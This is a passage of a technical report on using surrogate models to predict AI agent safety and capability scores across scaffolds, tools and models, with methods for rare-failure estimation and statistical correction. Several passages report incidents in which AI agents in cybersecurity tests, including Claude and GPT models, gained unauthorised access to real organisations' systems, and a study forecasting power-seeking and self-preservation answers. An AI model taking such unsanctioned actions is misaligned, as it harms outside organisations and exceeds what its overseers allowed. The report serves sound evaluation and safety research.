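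Suppose a BBQ passage describes a dispute between Robert and Margaret, the question is who lied, and one of the options is "not answerable". A worker might receive only the question "What does the passage suggest about Robert?", with no indication that "not answerable" is an acceptable conclusion.

Gringras recorded the inputs to each call in 150 map-reduce runs. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the first call, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. Some of the original questions had no options to pass on.

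Gringras then built a variant that adds the options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. Gringras tested it with five models on 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions. The table gives the number of safe answers out of 200.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
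| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

In total, map-reduce gave 173 fewer safe answers than direct prompting, and the variant recovered 103 of them, or 60%. The share caused by missing options may differ from 60%, because the added instruction also changed the workers' prompts.

Longer reasoning does not seem to cause the loss of accuracy under map-reduce. In a separate test on 200 questions, Gringras asked five models to reason step by step in a single call. The changes in their accuracy ranged from −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered it by 5.5 to 30 points.

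### Could a better encoding have predicted the loss?

Gringras concludes that evaluators must test each configuration to get useful safety measurements. Gringras did not compare direct tests with a surrogate, so readers can only infer from the published counts whether a better encoding would have predicted the results.

If the encoding has a column for whether the workers receive the answer options, the surrogate cannot estimate that column's coefficient without map-reduce results. Direct prompting, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold all keep the options, so the column never varies across them.

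A surrogate trained on data from elsewhere could even predict a change in the wrong direction. In another experiment, five models answered the same questions with and without options. They scored higher without the options on both BBQ (99.2% against 94.3%) and TruthfulQA (85.0% against 79.3%), although Gringras scored the two formats by different methods. A surrogate trained on that comparison would predict that removing the options raises safety scores. In map-reduce, where the workers don't see the options, the scores fell, perhaps because the final call still has to pick an option using the workers' answers.

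The column becomes useful once the training data include map-reduce. For example, a surrogate could use the direct and ordinary map-reduce results in the last table to predict the score of the variant with restored options. Given only the label "map-reduce", it would predict the ordinary map-reduce score, with an average error of 10.3 points across the five models. If it attributed the whole loss to missing options, it would predict the direct score, with an average error of 7.0 points. The encoding removes about a third of the error, but its predictions are still too high and would overstate the safety of all five models.

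A small comparison supports the encoding more strongly. Gringras also tested a map-reduce chain built in LangChain, a framework for building agents. The workers in this chain do see the original question. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 4 points in the LangChain version and 28 points in Gringras's own map-reduce. What the workers receive predicts the result better here than the name "map-reduce", which both scaffolds share.

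The multi-agent scaffold keeps the answer options, so missing options cannot explain its 7.6-point loss on BBQ. Its review instructions are a more likely cause. Gringras varied the instructions in chains that always made four calls. The strongest instructions to check for bias lowered BBQ accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. Most of the loss came from questions whose passage contained the answer, and the models increasingly called these questions unanswerable. The strongest instructions to check for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy for all six models, by 0.4 to 18.7 points. The text of the instructions might therefore help a surrogate predict the direction of an effect, but the size varies greatly between models.

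None of these features explains why Opus became more sycophantic in map-reduce and Llama less so, since both ran in the same scaffold. The sub-questions the models wrote may help explain the difference. Opus repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions in its sub-questions for 50% of the items, and Llama for 26%. Across all five models, final answers were sycophantic 75% of the time when the sub-questions repeated these details and 60% when they didn't. A company could measure how often a model repeats them by running only the first call. But DeepSeek repeated them most often, for 58% of items, and lost only 4.2 points, so this rate alone would not have predicted the size of the changes.

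These comparisons support a weaker version of Gringras's conclusion. A description of what a scaffold does to the input can show which new scaffolds are likely to behave differently, and the company should test those first. Such descriptions are not reliable enough to replace the tests.

The study also measures bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, which are only proxies for more serious risks such as deception or help with weapons. The scaffolds are simple and lack web search or other outside tools. Gringras built the evaluation pipeline mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, so details such as the prompt format may suit that model. Without Opus, the average loss in map-reduce falls from 7.3 to 5.6 points.

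The scoring rule also affects the results. Gringras's software could not extract an answer from 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice responses in map-reduce. Opus loses 14.7 points on the multiple-choice benchmarks if these responses count as unsafe and 10.7 if they are excluded. A surrogate trained on the scores would learn the effect of that choice along with the model's behaviour.

### Rare failures

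About a quarter of direct responses in Gringras's study were unsafe, so a few hundred questions give a usable estimate of that rate. But the failures that worry evaluators most, such as an agent attacking a real organisation, may happen only once in thousands of runs.

Suppose an agent completes 300 test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the test cannot rule out a failure rate of 1%. An agent with that rate would fail about 100 times in 10,000 tasks. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure and would cost $24,000 per configuration at the earlier price of $0.80 per attempt.

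Combining results from many configurations does not solve the problem, because it estimates the average failure rate and the company needs to find the exceptions. If the company sees no failures in 500 attempts at each of 200 configurations, the average failure rate across them is probably below 0.003%. But suppose one configuration in 100 fails 10% of the time and the other 99 never fail. A surrogate that predicts 0% for all of them has an average error of only 0.1 percentage points, so it would score very well in a hold-out test while missing the only dangerous configuration. A hierarchical model can make this worse because it pulls estimates towards the group average.

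Access to a tool can also make a behaviour possible. An agent without a network connection cannot contact a stranger, however many times the evaluator runs it.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw AI agents take unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations that offline tests could not have produced. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted cybersecurity exercises. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. An agent took such action in 10 of the runs.

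| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The rate was 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 8% average across all runs would describe neither model. The 44 clean runs of the other models are consistent with a rate of up to 6.6%, even if those models all share the same rate.

These figures apply only to AISI's unusual conditions. Some prompts wrongly implied that the exercise had no permitted solution, which may have encouraged the agents to look for unpermitted ones. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

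### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A test can provide information about failures that don't occur during it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response. A query with a probability of 0.1% will usually produce a harmless answer, but it is riskier than one with a probability of 0.0001%.

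The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p for 100 to 1,000 queries, either from the probabilities that the model gives to particular words or by sampling many answers.
2. Take the ten highest values.
3. Convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of how rare such a query is.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

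Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability p of 0.01%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 0.1%. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. The method assumes that every further tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by 0.75 again, so it forecasts a probability of 0.56% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 2.1% for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries.

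In one experiment, Jones and colleagues varied a deployment setting, the system prompt. They generated 100,000 prompts for assistants with different jobs and personalities, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and copying itself elsewhere. They used a sample of up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer among up to 90,000 others. The average error was 14 percentage points on questions where no sampled prompt had pushed that probability above 50%.

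This is the closest the work comes to predicting across configurations. All the prompts came from the same generator, and the forecast does not identify the dangerous prompt. Jones and colleagues did not vary tools or scaffolds, or study cases where deployment queries differ in kind from test queries.

The company could try the same approach with configurations in place of queries, testing a random 200 to forecast the failure rate in the worst of the 11,520. This would require measurable failure rates in at least ten configurations, which could take thousands of runs each. The forecast would fail if one untested tool switched the behaviour on, because the risk would then jump instead of following the line.

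Other methods reduce the computation needed to measure a rare behaviour directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws outputs from a less safe model and corrects for the difference. If a harmful output is 1,000 times as likely from that model as from the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The paper also predicts average and worst-case harm on new queries. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but repeatedly shift the sampling towards partial answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the chance of extreme behaviour under one specified distribution of prompts. Such methods could speed up a direct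 test of one configuration, but a new tool or scaffold would still require a new estimate.

### When the recorded configuration is wrong

A surrogate also depends on accurate records of how each evaluation was run. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off. The models then gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its prompts had described the environment as a simulation without internet access, and that a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner caused the error.

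The three incidents involved only six runs, so a spot check of 300 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 1% chance of including any of those runs. Even the large review missed some transcripts with internet access, which Anthropic later discovered. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026.

A commentary in SC Media describes a similar OpenAI evaluation run with the testing company Irregular. A fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real site. Irregular later said that its customers' disclosures all traced to the same issue in one evaluation scenario. One faulty environment can therefore cause results from several developers to be mislabelled in the same way.

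Such errors can distort a surrogate's predictions. Suppose an unsanctioned action occurs in 8% of online runs and never offline, but a tenth of the runs labelled "offline" were actually online. The surrogate would learn an offline failure rate of 0.8%, and might attribute it to the model or the prompt. Labelling offline runs as online creates false reassurance. If 300 runs labelled "online" show no failures, but half of them had no working connection, they rule out only online failure rates above about 2%, rather than the 1% that 300 online runs would support.

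The encoding also needs separate columns for whether the model had internet access and for what its prompt said about that access. A model may attack a website more readily when the prompt describes every target as simulated. Results from the faulty runs are therefore a poor guide to properly isolated tests and to ordinary online use.

Results from ordinary benchmarks can be mislabelled too. Gringras discarded 2,000 sycophancy results recorded under Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them, so the sycophancy table has only five models. A configuration error also limited the scaffolds to 1,024 output tokens, half the planned number.

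Evaluators can catch some of these errors by measuring the settings at the start of each run instead of copying them from the plan. For example, a script inside the test environment could try to reach an outside address that the evaluators control and save the result. The SC Media commentary recommends keeping a dated record of every run, including the environment version, the network policy actually in force, and the model and safeguard settings. If the evaluators later find a fault, those records show which runs to relabel before refitting the surrogate.

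## Correcting predictions with a few direct tests

An evaluator can measure a surrogate's error on one configuration by running that configuration on a small random sample of tasks. The average error on the sample then corrects the predicted score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe the general method, which has two steps:

1. Average the surrogate's predictions over all the tasks.
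2. Run the configuration on a random sample of tasks, and add the average difference between the actual and predicted results.

With N tasks in total and n in the sample, the estimate is

(1/N) × Σ fᵢ + (1/n) × Σ (yⱼ − fⱼ),

where f is the predicted chance of success on a task and y is the actual result, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the surrogate is 10 points too optimistic on every task, the sample will show an average error of about −10 points, and the correction will remove it. Survey statisticians use the same formula under the name "difference estimator". AIPW, the only method that beat a plain average on stronger models in the study by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, works in much the same way.

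### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 400 tasks, and the surrogate predicts an average success rate of 0.62 for an untested configuration. The company runs 60 randomly chosen tasks, and the results average 0.05 below the predictions for those tasks. The corrected estimate is 0.62 − 0.05 = 0.57.

Its standard error is

√(σ²_e / n + σ²_f / N),

where σ_e is the standard deviation of the errors on single tasks and σ_f is the standard deviation of the predictions. If these are 0.38 and 0.30, the standard error is √(0.38² / 60 + 0.30² / 400), or about 0.051. The raw results have a standard deviation of 0.49, so the 60 tests alone would give a standard error of 0.49 / √60, or 0.063. The corrected estimate is as precise as 91 direct tests without a surrogate.

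The correction beats direct testing alone when

σ²_e + (n / N) × σ²_f < σ²_y,

where σ_y is the standard deviation of the raw results. In the example, the left side is 0.158 and the right side is 0.240.

Knowing which tasks are hard helps correct the predictions, though it is little use for choosing between configurations. If the 60 sampled tasks happen to be unusually hard, the surrogate predicts low success rates for them, so the evaluator does not mistake a hard sample for a weak configuration.

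The gain is still modest. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 67%, and the surrogate has saved 31 attempts, worth about $25 at $0.80 each. A company that spent $80,000 on a surrogate for this purpose alone would need about 3,200 configurations to recover the cost. The method makes more sense for a company that already has a surrogate.

These standard errors treat the 400 tasks as a sample from a broader range of work. If the company wants the score on only those 400 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.045 with the surrogate and 0.058 without it.

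### When the predictions are poor

A bad surrogate can make the estimate less precise. If the predictions in the example had the same spread but were unrelated to the results, the standard error would be 0.076, compared with 0.063 for direct tests alone.

*PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by adapting the method to the quality of the predictions. The evaluator multiplies every prediction in the formula by a weight, λ. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the surrogate. The most precise estimate uses

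λ = Cov(y, f) / [(1 + n / N) × σ²_f],

where Cov(y, f) is the covariance between results and predictions. The best weight in the worked example is about 0.90, which barely changes the standard error. For useless predictions, it is zero.

The weighted estimate is at least as precise as direct testing when there are enough tests. This guarantee is only approximate with 60 tests, because the evaluator has to estimate the weight from limited data.

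### Using the same tests for training and correction

The basic formula requires a surrogate that was not trained on the results used to correct it. A surrogate tends to fit its training data too closely, so its errors are smaller there than elsewhere. A surrogate trained only on other configurations meets this requirement. But the company may also want to use the 60 new results to improve the predictions.

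An evaluator with 60 direct test results could train a surrogate on 30 and use the other 30 to correct its predictions, but then each step uses only half the data. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid this by dividing the results into groups, typically ten. For each group, they train a surrogate on all the other groups and measure its errors on the one left out, so every result contributes to both training and correction. In an example estimating Amazon deforestation from satellite images, this gave narrower confidence intervals than either splitting the data or using the field measurements alone.

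### CollabEval

Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, apply this method to AI evaluation. They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each task. Older models have results for many or all tasks, while new models have results for only a few. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run each new model on a random subset of tasks.
2. Divide those tasks into ten groups.
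3. Hide the new models' results on one group, then fill every gap in the table by matrix completion.
4. Repeat this for each group, so that every tested task has a prediction made without its own result.
5. For each untested task, average the ten predictions.
6. Correct each new model's average prediction with its errors on the tested tasks, using a weight like the one in *PPI++*.

The confidence intervals are valid even if the matrix completion is inaccurate, as long as its predictions stabilise as the amount of data grows. This validity is guaranteed only for large samples.

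Fisch and colleagues tested the method on five sets of existing results by hiding part of each set and checking the estimates against the full results. The table shows how much narrower the intervals were than with ordinary random sampling when new models ran half of the tasks. For the last column, they used an IRT model to fill in the missing data, which was possible only for the two benchmarks with pass-or-fail results.

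| Benchmark | Systems | Matrix completion | IRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, following instructions | 17 new, 204 older | 11.5% | |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions | 6 new, 102 older | 10.6% | 1.7% |
| Attributed QA, answers supported by evidence | 21 | 17.3% | |
| WMT24++, translation into 55 languages | 15 | 12.9% | |
| SWE-bench, software engineering | 12 | 10.5% | 5.9% |

For the last three benchmarks, Fisch and colleagues treated one or two systems at a time as new and the rest as older.

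The savings were larger when new models ran fewer tasks. With 10% to 20% of the tasks, the intervals for single models were more than 20% narrower on average. On average across the benchmarks, CollabEval with about 45% of the tasks matched the precision of ordinary sampling with 60%. On a 500-task benchmark, that would mean 225 runs instead of 300, saving $60 per configuration at $0.80 per run.

The 90% intervals contained the true score about 90% of the time, even when the older models were few or weak. Weak older models made the intervals wider but did not bias them. When the researchers filled the gaps with uncorrected predictions, the intervals contained the true score less than 90% of the time.

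The SWE-bench data come closest to the company's problem, but all 12 systems used the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. The experiment therefore tests how well the method predicts results for new models, but not for new scaffolds. With a new scaffold, the correction would still remove the bias, but the savings might be smaller.

### A limit on the savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how much a cheap score can save. They studied language models that judge other models' answers in place of human experts. With unlimited judgements, the corrected estimate is worth at most

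1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many expert labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores.

This formula also applies to surrogates, because the theory behind it covers any easier-to-obtain substitute for the true score. In the worked example, the correlation between predictions and results is about 0.63, so adding predictions to the 60 direct tests could never make the estimate more precise than about 100 direct tests alone would, however many tasks the surrogate predicted. The SWE-bench intervals in CollabEval imply a similar correlation.

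Dorner and colleagues' main result is a stricter limit for judges. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half. In their experiments on MMLU and the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the reduction was larger only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

The factor of two does not directly apply to surrogates. It holds under a condition that compares how well the judge and the evaluated model perform the same task, and a surrogate does not attempt the task. Suppose a configuration has a 95% chance of success on half of the tasks and a 5% chance on the other half. The predictions of a surrogate that correctly separates the two halves have a correlation of 0.9 with the results, so the surrogate could reduce the number of direct tests needed by a factor of about five.

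For agents, chance variation between attempts also limits how much a surrogate can save. The earlier budget example assumed a variance of 0.15 between tasks and 0.09 between repeated attempts at the same task. Even a surrogate that gave the exact probability of success on every task could not predict which attempts would succeed. ρ² therefore cannot exceed 0.15 / 0.24, or 0.625, and the largest possible saving is a factor of about 2.7.

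Dorner and colleagues also show why predictions need correcting even when most of them are right. A judge that agrees with the true score on 90% of answers can still overestimate or underestimate a model's average by 10 points. If it overestimates one model and underestimates another, it can reverse their order even when their true scores differ by almost 20 points. A surrogate that correctly predicts success or failure on 90% of tasks can make the same errors.

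### Choosing informative tasks

Random sampling uses some of the testing budget on tasks whose results are easy to predict. Active testing uses a surrogate to choose more informative tasks, then reweights the results to correct for the uneven selection. The adaptive tests described earlier also choose informative tasks, but they use the IRT formula to turn the results into a score.

Most work on active testing estimates a model's average loss, a number that is larger for worse answers. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The evaluator draws tasks with a probability proportional to the loss that the surrogate expects. If the evaluator draws M of N tasks without replacement, the m-th result gets the weight

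v = 1 + [(N − M) / (N − m)] × [1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1],

where q is the probability with which the evaluator chose that task. The estimate is the average of the weighted losses.

If every remaining task is equally likely to be chosen, all the weights are 1. When an evaluator draws 60 of 400 tasks and the first task was twice as likely to be chosen as under random sampling, its result gets a weight of 0.57. If it was half as likely, the weight is 1.85. The weights remove the selection bias even if the surrogate is poor, but a failure on a task that the surrogate predicted was almost certain to succeed can get a very large weight.

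Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's computation enough to make it practical for language models. Earlier versions retrained the surrogate repeatedly as new results arrived. Berrada and colleagues instead gave a language model a few labelled examples in its prompt and used it as a fixed surrogate. They evaluated versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 3 on text classification and multiple-choice questions.

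In the main experiments, which used four datasets and up to 400 labels, active testing reduced the typical squared error by 32% compared with random sampling. Random sampling would need roughly 1.5 times as many labels to match this. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters also worked for a target model ten times larger.

These experiments cover the case where correct answers are expensive and model runs are cheap. For a company testing agents, the runs are usually the expensive part, because the benchmark already includes the tests that decide success. Berrada and colleagues tried a version for that situation, using the surrogate to choose which questions the target model answers. It beat random selection on three of four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth. The datasets contained short texts to classify, so the result is only indirect evidence for long agent tasks.

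Wrong labels can distort the results of active testing. On a set of film reviews, the method performed badly when the 70-billion-parameter Llama model evaluated a version of itself, because the target model had a very high loss on a group of examples. The researchers inspected the 45 most extreme and found that 75% were mislabelled. The problem disappeared after they removed the 136 examples with the highest losses. In an agent benchmark, a faulty test that rejects correct solutions could have the same effect.

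The evaluator also needs to know how accurate the estimate is. Berrada and colleagues resampled the weighted losses 1,000 times to estimate the method's mean squared error, then put an approximate 95% interval around that figure. These intervals contained the true squared error 88% of the time. With at least 100 labels, coverage was about 94% in most runs. The intervals are for the method's error, not the model's score. The resampling ignores that each choice of task depends on the earlier ones, so the intervals have no mathematical guarantee. An evaluator with only 60 tests should treat them as a rough check.

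### Relying on the surrogate for the estimate

An active surrogate estimator uses direct tests only to train the surrogate. The surrogate then predicts the loss on every task, and the average prediction is the final estimate. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) developed the method for image classifiers in *Active Surrogate Estimators*. They choose the next example to test by how much different versions of the surrogate disagree about it, giving more weight to disagreements that would affect the estimated loss.

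The method has no correction step, so the estimate inherits the surrogate's error. Kossen and colleagues divided the total error into three parts, caused by the limited number of examples, the limits of the type of surrogate, and imperfect training. At the start of one experiment, the first two made up about 0.03% of the error, and imperfect training caused almost all of the rest.

A good surrogate can estimate a classifier's loss accurately without any new labels. Kossen and colleagues trained surrogates for three image datasets on the same 40,000 images used to train the classifier. The surrogates' estimates were more accurate than those from active testing with 50 new labels. The problem was easier because the test images came from the same source as the training images.

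In another experiment, the researchers removed all handwritten 7s from the training data but kept them in the test data. The method worked only when they retrained the surrogate during testing. Berrada and colleagues compared the method, using a fixed surrogate, with weighted active testing on language models. The method did well in one case, on a hate speech dataset, but was significantly worse in the others.

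A new scaffold could cause the same problem as the missing digit. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the additive model underestimated Claude Opus 5's score in OpenHands by 25.8 points. An active surrogate estimator would repeat that error until the surrogate had learned from enough new results. Prediction-powered inference would correct the error on average from the first random sample, although a small sample would leave a wide confidence interval.

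### Averages and single configurations

The company could also apply the correction to configurations instead of tasks. It would predict the scores of all 11,320 untested configurations, fully test 40 chosen at random, and correct the average prediction by the mean error on those 40. If the errors had a standard deviation of 8 points, the correction would have a standard error of 1.3 points.

That correction would not make the individual predictions reliable. When the additive model predicts each of Li and colleagues' 20 results on Terminal-Bench 4 with that result hidden, its positive and negative errors cancel exactly. The average correction is therefore zero, but the predictions are still off by 7.6 points on average. A company that used the corrected predictions to choose a configuration would make the same choice as before.

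To correct the prediction for a configuration, the company has to test that configuration. Sixty tests cost $48, so running 60 on each of the 11,320 configurations would cost about $543,000. Doing so for a shortlist of 20 would cost $960.

The company should not reuse one configuration's correction for another. If the surrogate is 10 points too high for Claude in PI and 15 points too low for GPT in PI, applying Claude's correction to both would leave the GPT estimate 25 points too low. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly warns that, with LLM judges, comparisons between models are more fragile than estimates for one model, because a correction may not suit both models equally well.

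Fisch and colleagues measured the benefit of running two new models on the same tasks. Sharing tasks had little effect on estimates for single models but made estimates of the difference between them much more precise. When few tasks had results, combining shared tasks with their correction narrowed the intervals for differences by more than 30% on average, compared with using separate random samples and no correction.

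If the company calculates 90% intervals for 20 configurations, about two will miss the true score on average. To have at least a 90% chance that all 20 contain the true scores, it can use 99.5% intervals, which are about 70% wider.

The formula can also understate uncertainty when failures are rare. Suppose the surrogate predicts that a configuration will never delete the wrong file, and 60 direct tests show no such failure. Every measured error is then zero, so the formula gives a corrected failure rate of 0% with a standard error of zero, even though 60 tests without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of almost 5%.

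## Choosing a configuration and knowing when to test again

The company eventually has to choose one of its 11,520 configurations. If it picks the one with the highest predicted score, the actual score will usually be lower than predicted, because overestimated configurations are more likely to rank at the top. This can happen even when the surrogate's errors average zero over all configurations.

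### The best prediction is usually too high

Suppose 100 configurations would all score 60% in a direct test, and the surrogate's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the 100 predictions will be 72.5% on average. The company picks that configuration, expects 72.5% and gets 60%. The gap grows slowly with the number of configurations:

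| Equally good configurations | Average overestimate for the top one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points |
| 1,000 | 16.2 points |
| 11,520 | 19.4 points |

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call this the "selection tax". They prove that it averages at most 2σ√(ln N) for N candidates, if the errors average zero and extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For 100 candidates and a σ of 5 points, the limit is 21.5 points.

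An additive surrogate's errors are correlated. If it overestimates the planning prompt's effect by 2 points, every prediction with that prompt is 2 points too high. If the company's ten settings contribute equally and independently to the 5-point error, the highest of the 11,520 predictions is about 11.5 points too high, instead of the 19.4 points for uncorrelated errors.

Real configurations also differ in quality. If the true scores of the 100 configurations average 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top prediction averages 77.7%, while the chosen configuration's true score averages 68.9%, compared with 72.5% for the best configuration. The choice is still good, but the predicted gain over the average is twice the real one. Pulling every prediction halfway towards 60% would correct this, and the hierarchical formula described earlier gives that weight when the true scores and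 the surrogate's errors have equal standard deviations. The correction depends on a good estimate of the surrogate's error.

### Auditing the choice instead of the average

Ma and Zhao studied when a surrogate's choices are safe, using three sets of machine-learning designs in which every candidate had a measured result. Two sets contain 1,152 and 576 configurations of a conventional learning algorithm, and the third contains 15,625 small neural network designs. Ma and Zhao fitted surrogates to between 40 and 400 candidates, used them to choose candidates from random pools, and compared the predicted and measured results for each choice. They counted a failure when the prediction exceeded the measured result by more than a fixed tolerance, which was 5% of the range of scores for the first two sets.

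An ordinary audit tests random candidates and counts how many the surrogate overestimates. On the set of 576, two surrogates built with the same method overestimated 24.7% and 25.2% of candidates. When used to choose from pools of 1,000 draws, the first never failed and the second always did. They differed in which candidates they overestimated, and overestimating a poor candidate does no harm if its prediction is still too low for it to be chosen.

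Ordinary audits can also reject a safe surrogate. One deliberately cautious surrogate overestimated 4.8% of random candidates but never failed when used to choose from pools of 100. An evaluator who wants a failure rate below 1%, and knows only the overall share of overestimates, has to assume that any overestimated candidate in the pool might be chosen. The share would then have to be at most 0.01%, since 100 × 0.01% is 1%.

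Ma and Zhao instead repeat the choice itself. Each time, the evaluator draws a pool of candidates, uses the surrogate to choose one, and tests only that one. This gave the correct verdict in every case they examined. They also showed that the conformal guarantee can fail badly for a selected configuration. They calibrated a lower limit on 120 random candidates so that the true score should fall below it at most 20% of the time. The guarantee held for new random candidates, but the true score fell below the limit for up to 99% of the candidates chosen using surrogates. When they calibrated limits on 120 chosen candidates, the true score fell below them at most 15% of the time.

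Ma and Zhao also fitted 432 surrogates and compared each one's R² with the score lost by trusting its choice. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across six test conditions. They also used a 120-round audit to estimate the chance that a random new candidate clearly beats the surrogate's choice. This estimate had correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the lost score. They acknowledge that this advantage is partly built in, because the audit imitates the use it is meant to predict.

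### More accurate surrogates can choose worse

Software engineers have studied the same question on databases, compilers and other configurable programs. *Accuracy Can Lie* (Chen, Gong and Chen, 2025) combined 10 kinds of surrogate with 17 tuning methods on 29 systems. Under some settings, a more accurate surrogate brought no improvement in up to 58% of cases and made the result worse in up to 24%. Surrogates updated during the search often helped, but those fitted only once made little difference or did harm. The company's surrogate is of the second kind unless the company refits it after testing its first choices.

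In the later study of 18 systems, discussed under adaptive selection, Chen and colleagues also compared surrogates by how closely they reproduced the overall shape of the real scores and how few misleading local peaks they had. On average, the surrogate preferred by this method led to better tuning on 14 of the 18 systems. Its advantage in individual comparisons was sometimes small. In one version of the test, it won 82.8% of comparisons on a code generator but only 54.7% on an image scaler.

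### What carries over to agents

Neither line of work tested AI agents. The selection tax should carry over, because it requires only that predictions contain errors and that someone picks the configuration with the highest prediction. Interactions between components may make it worse. If an additive model overestimates how well an AI model performs in an unsuitable scaffold, it repeats the error for every prompt and tool combination that uses that pair.

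The audit is harder to transfer to agents because they cost more to run. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of choices fail, an auditor would have to test about 300 choices without finding a failure, which would cost $120,000 at $400 each. Raising the limit to 10% reduces this to 29 choices and $11,600. Such an audit could suit a supplier that recommends configurations to many customers, each with different permitted models and tools. A company making a single choice can test the chosen configuration for $400.

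Agent results vary between attempts, so choosing the configuration with the highest score inflates measured scores too. Suppose the company fully tests 20 equally good configurations on the same 500 tasks. If repeated attempts at a task have a variance of 0.09, each score has a standard error of 1.3 points, and the highest of the 20 will be about 2.5 points too high. Testing the chosen configuration again and reporting only the second result removes this bias.

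The company should also decide whether it needs the best configuration or just a good one. Ma and Zhao prove that if results for one item provide no information about the others, a surrogate cannot reduce the number of direct tests needed to certify the best item on a fixed list. Finding items above a set standard is much easier. On the neural network designs, testing only the surrogate's choices took 25 times fewer tests for each top-1% design found than testing at random. After accounting for training and auditing the surrogate, the saving was 14-fold for a search that needed 100 such designs.

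### Which configurations to test directly

**The chosen configuration.** The company should test its top prediction, replace that prediction with the measured score, refit the surrogate and look at the new top prediction. Suppose the first choice is predicted at 72% and scores 61%, and the next is predicted at 70% and scores 66%. If the typical error is 5 points, the company might continue until no untested configuration is predicted above 61%, which is 5 points below the best measured score and so allows for a typical underestimate. Ma and Zhao tried a similar repair on simulated sets of 12,000 candidates. The surrogate became reliable again after 50 to 530 corrections when they started with the highest predictions, but was still unreliable after 6,400 random corrections.

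This procedure can still miss a configuration that the surrogate badly underrates, as the additive model underrated GPT-6 Astra in PI. Some tests should therefore cover configurations with uncertain predictions, especially untested model-scaffold pairs.

**Configurations near a threshold.** In the earlier example, where the requirement is 50% and the error is 5 points, the company should test any configuration it wants to use if the prediction lies between 42% and 58%. If it chose a configuration for its high prediction, it should test that configuration even if the prediction is above 58%.

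**Configurations with a new component.** If a surrogate was fitted without any results for a new scaffold, its error on that scaffold has not been measured. The first tests should pair the scaffold with several models, because testing with only one would not separate the scaffold's general effect from its interaction with that model.

If a severe failure would cost $50,000, a $400 test of the configuration is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of that failure by more than 0.8 percentage points. For rare failures, one benchmark run may be far too small to do that.

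### When to refit

A surrogate describes the configurations as they were when the company tested them. Developers' updates can make its training results out of date:

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| Model update | The new version in several scaffolds, treated as a new component |
| New scaffold version | That scaffold with every model |
| Different provider | The affected model, with rejected and truncated requests logged |
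| New tool | Matched configurations with the tool on and off, across models and scaffolds |
| New tasks or grading rules | A sample that includes every component |

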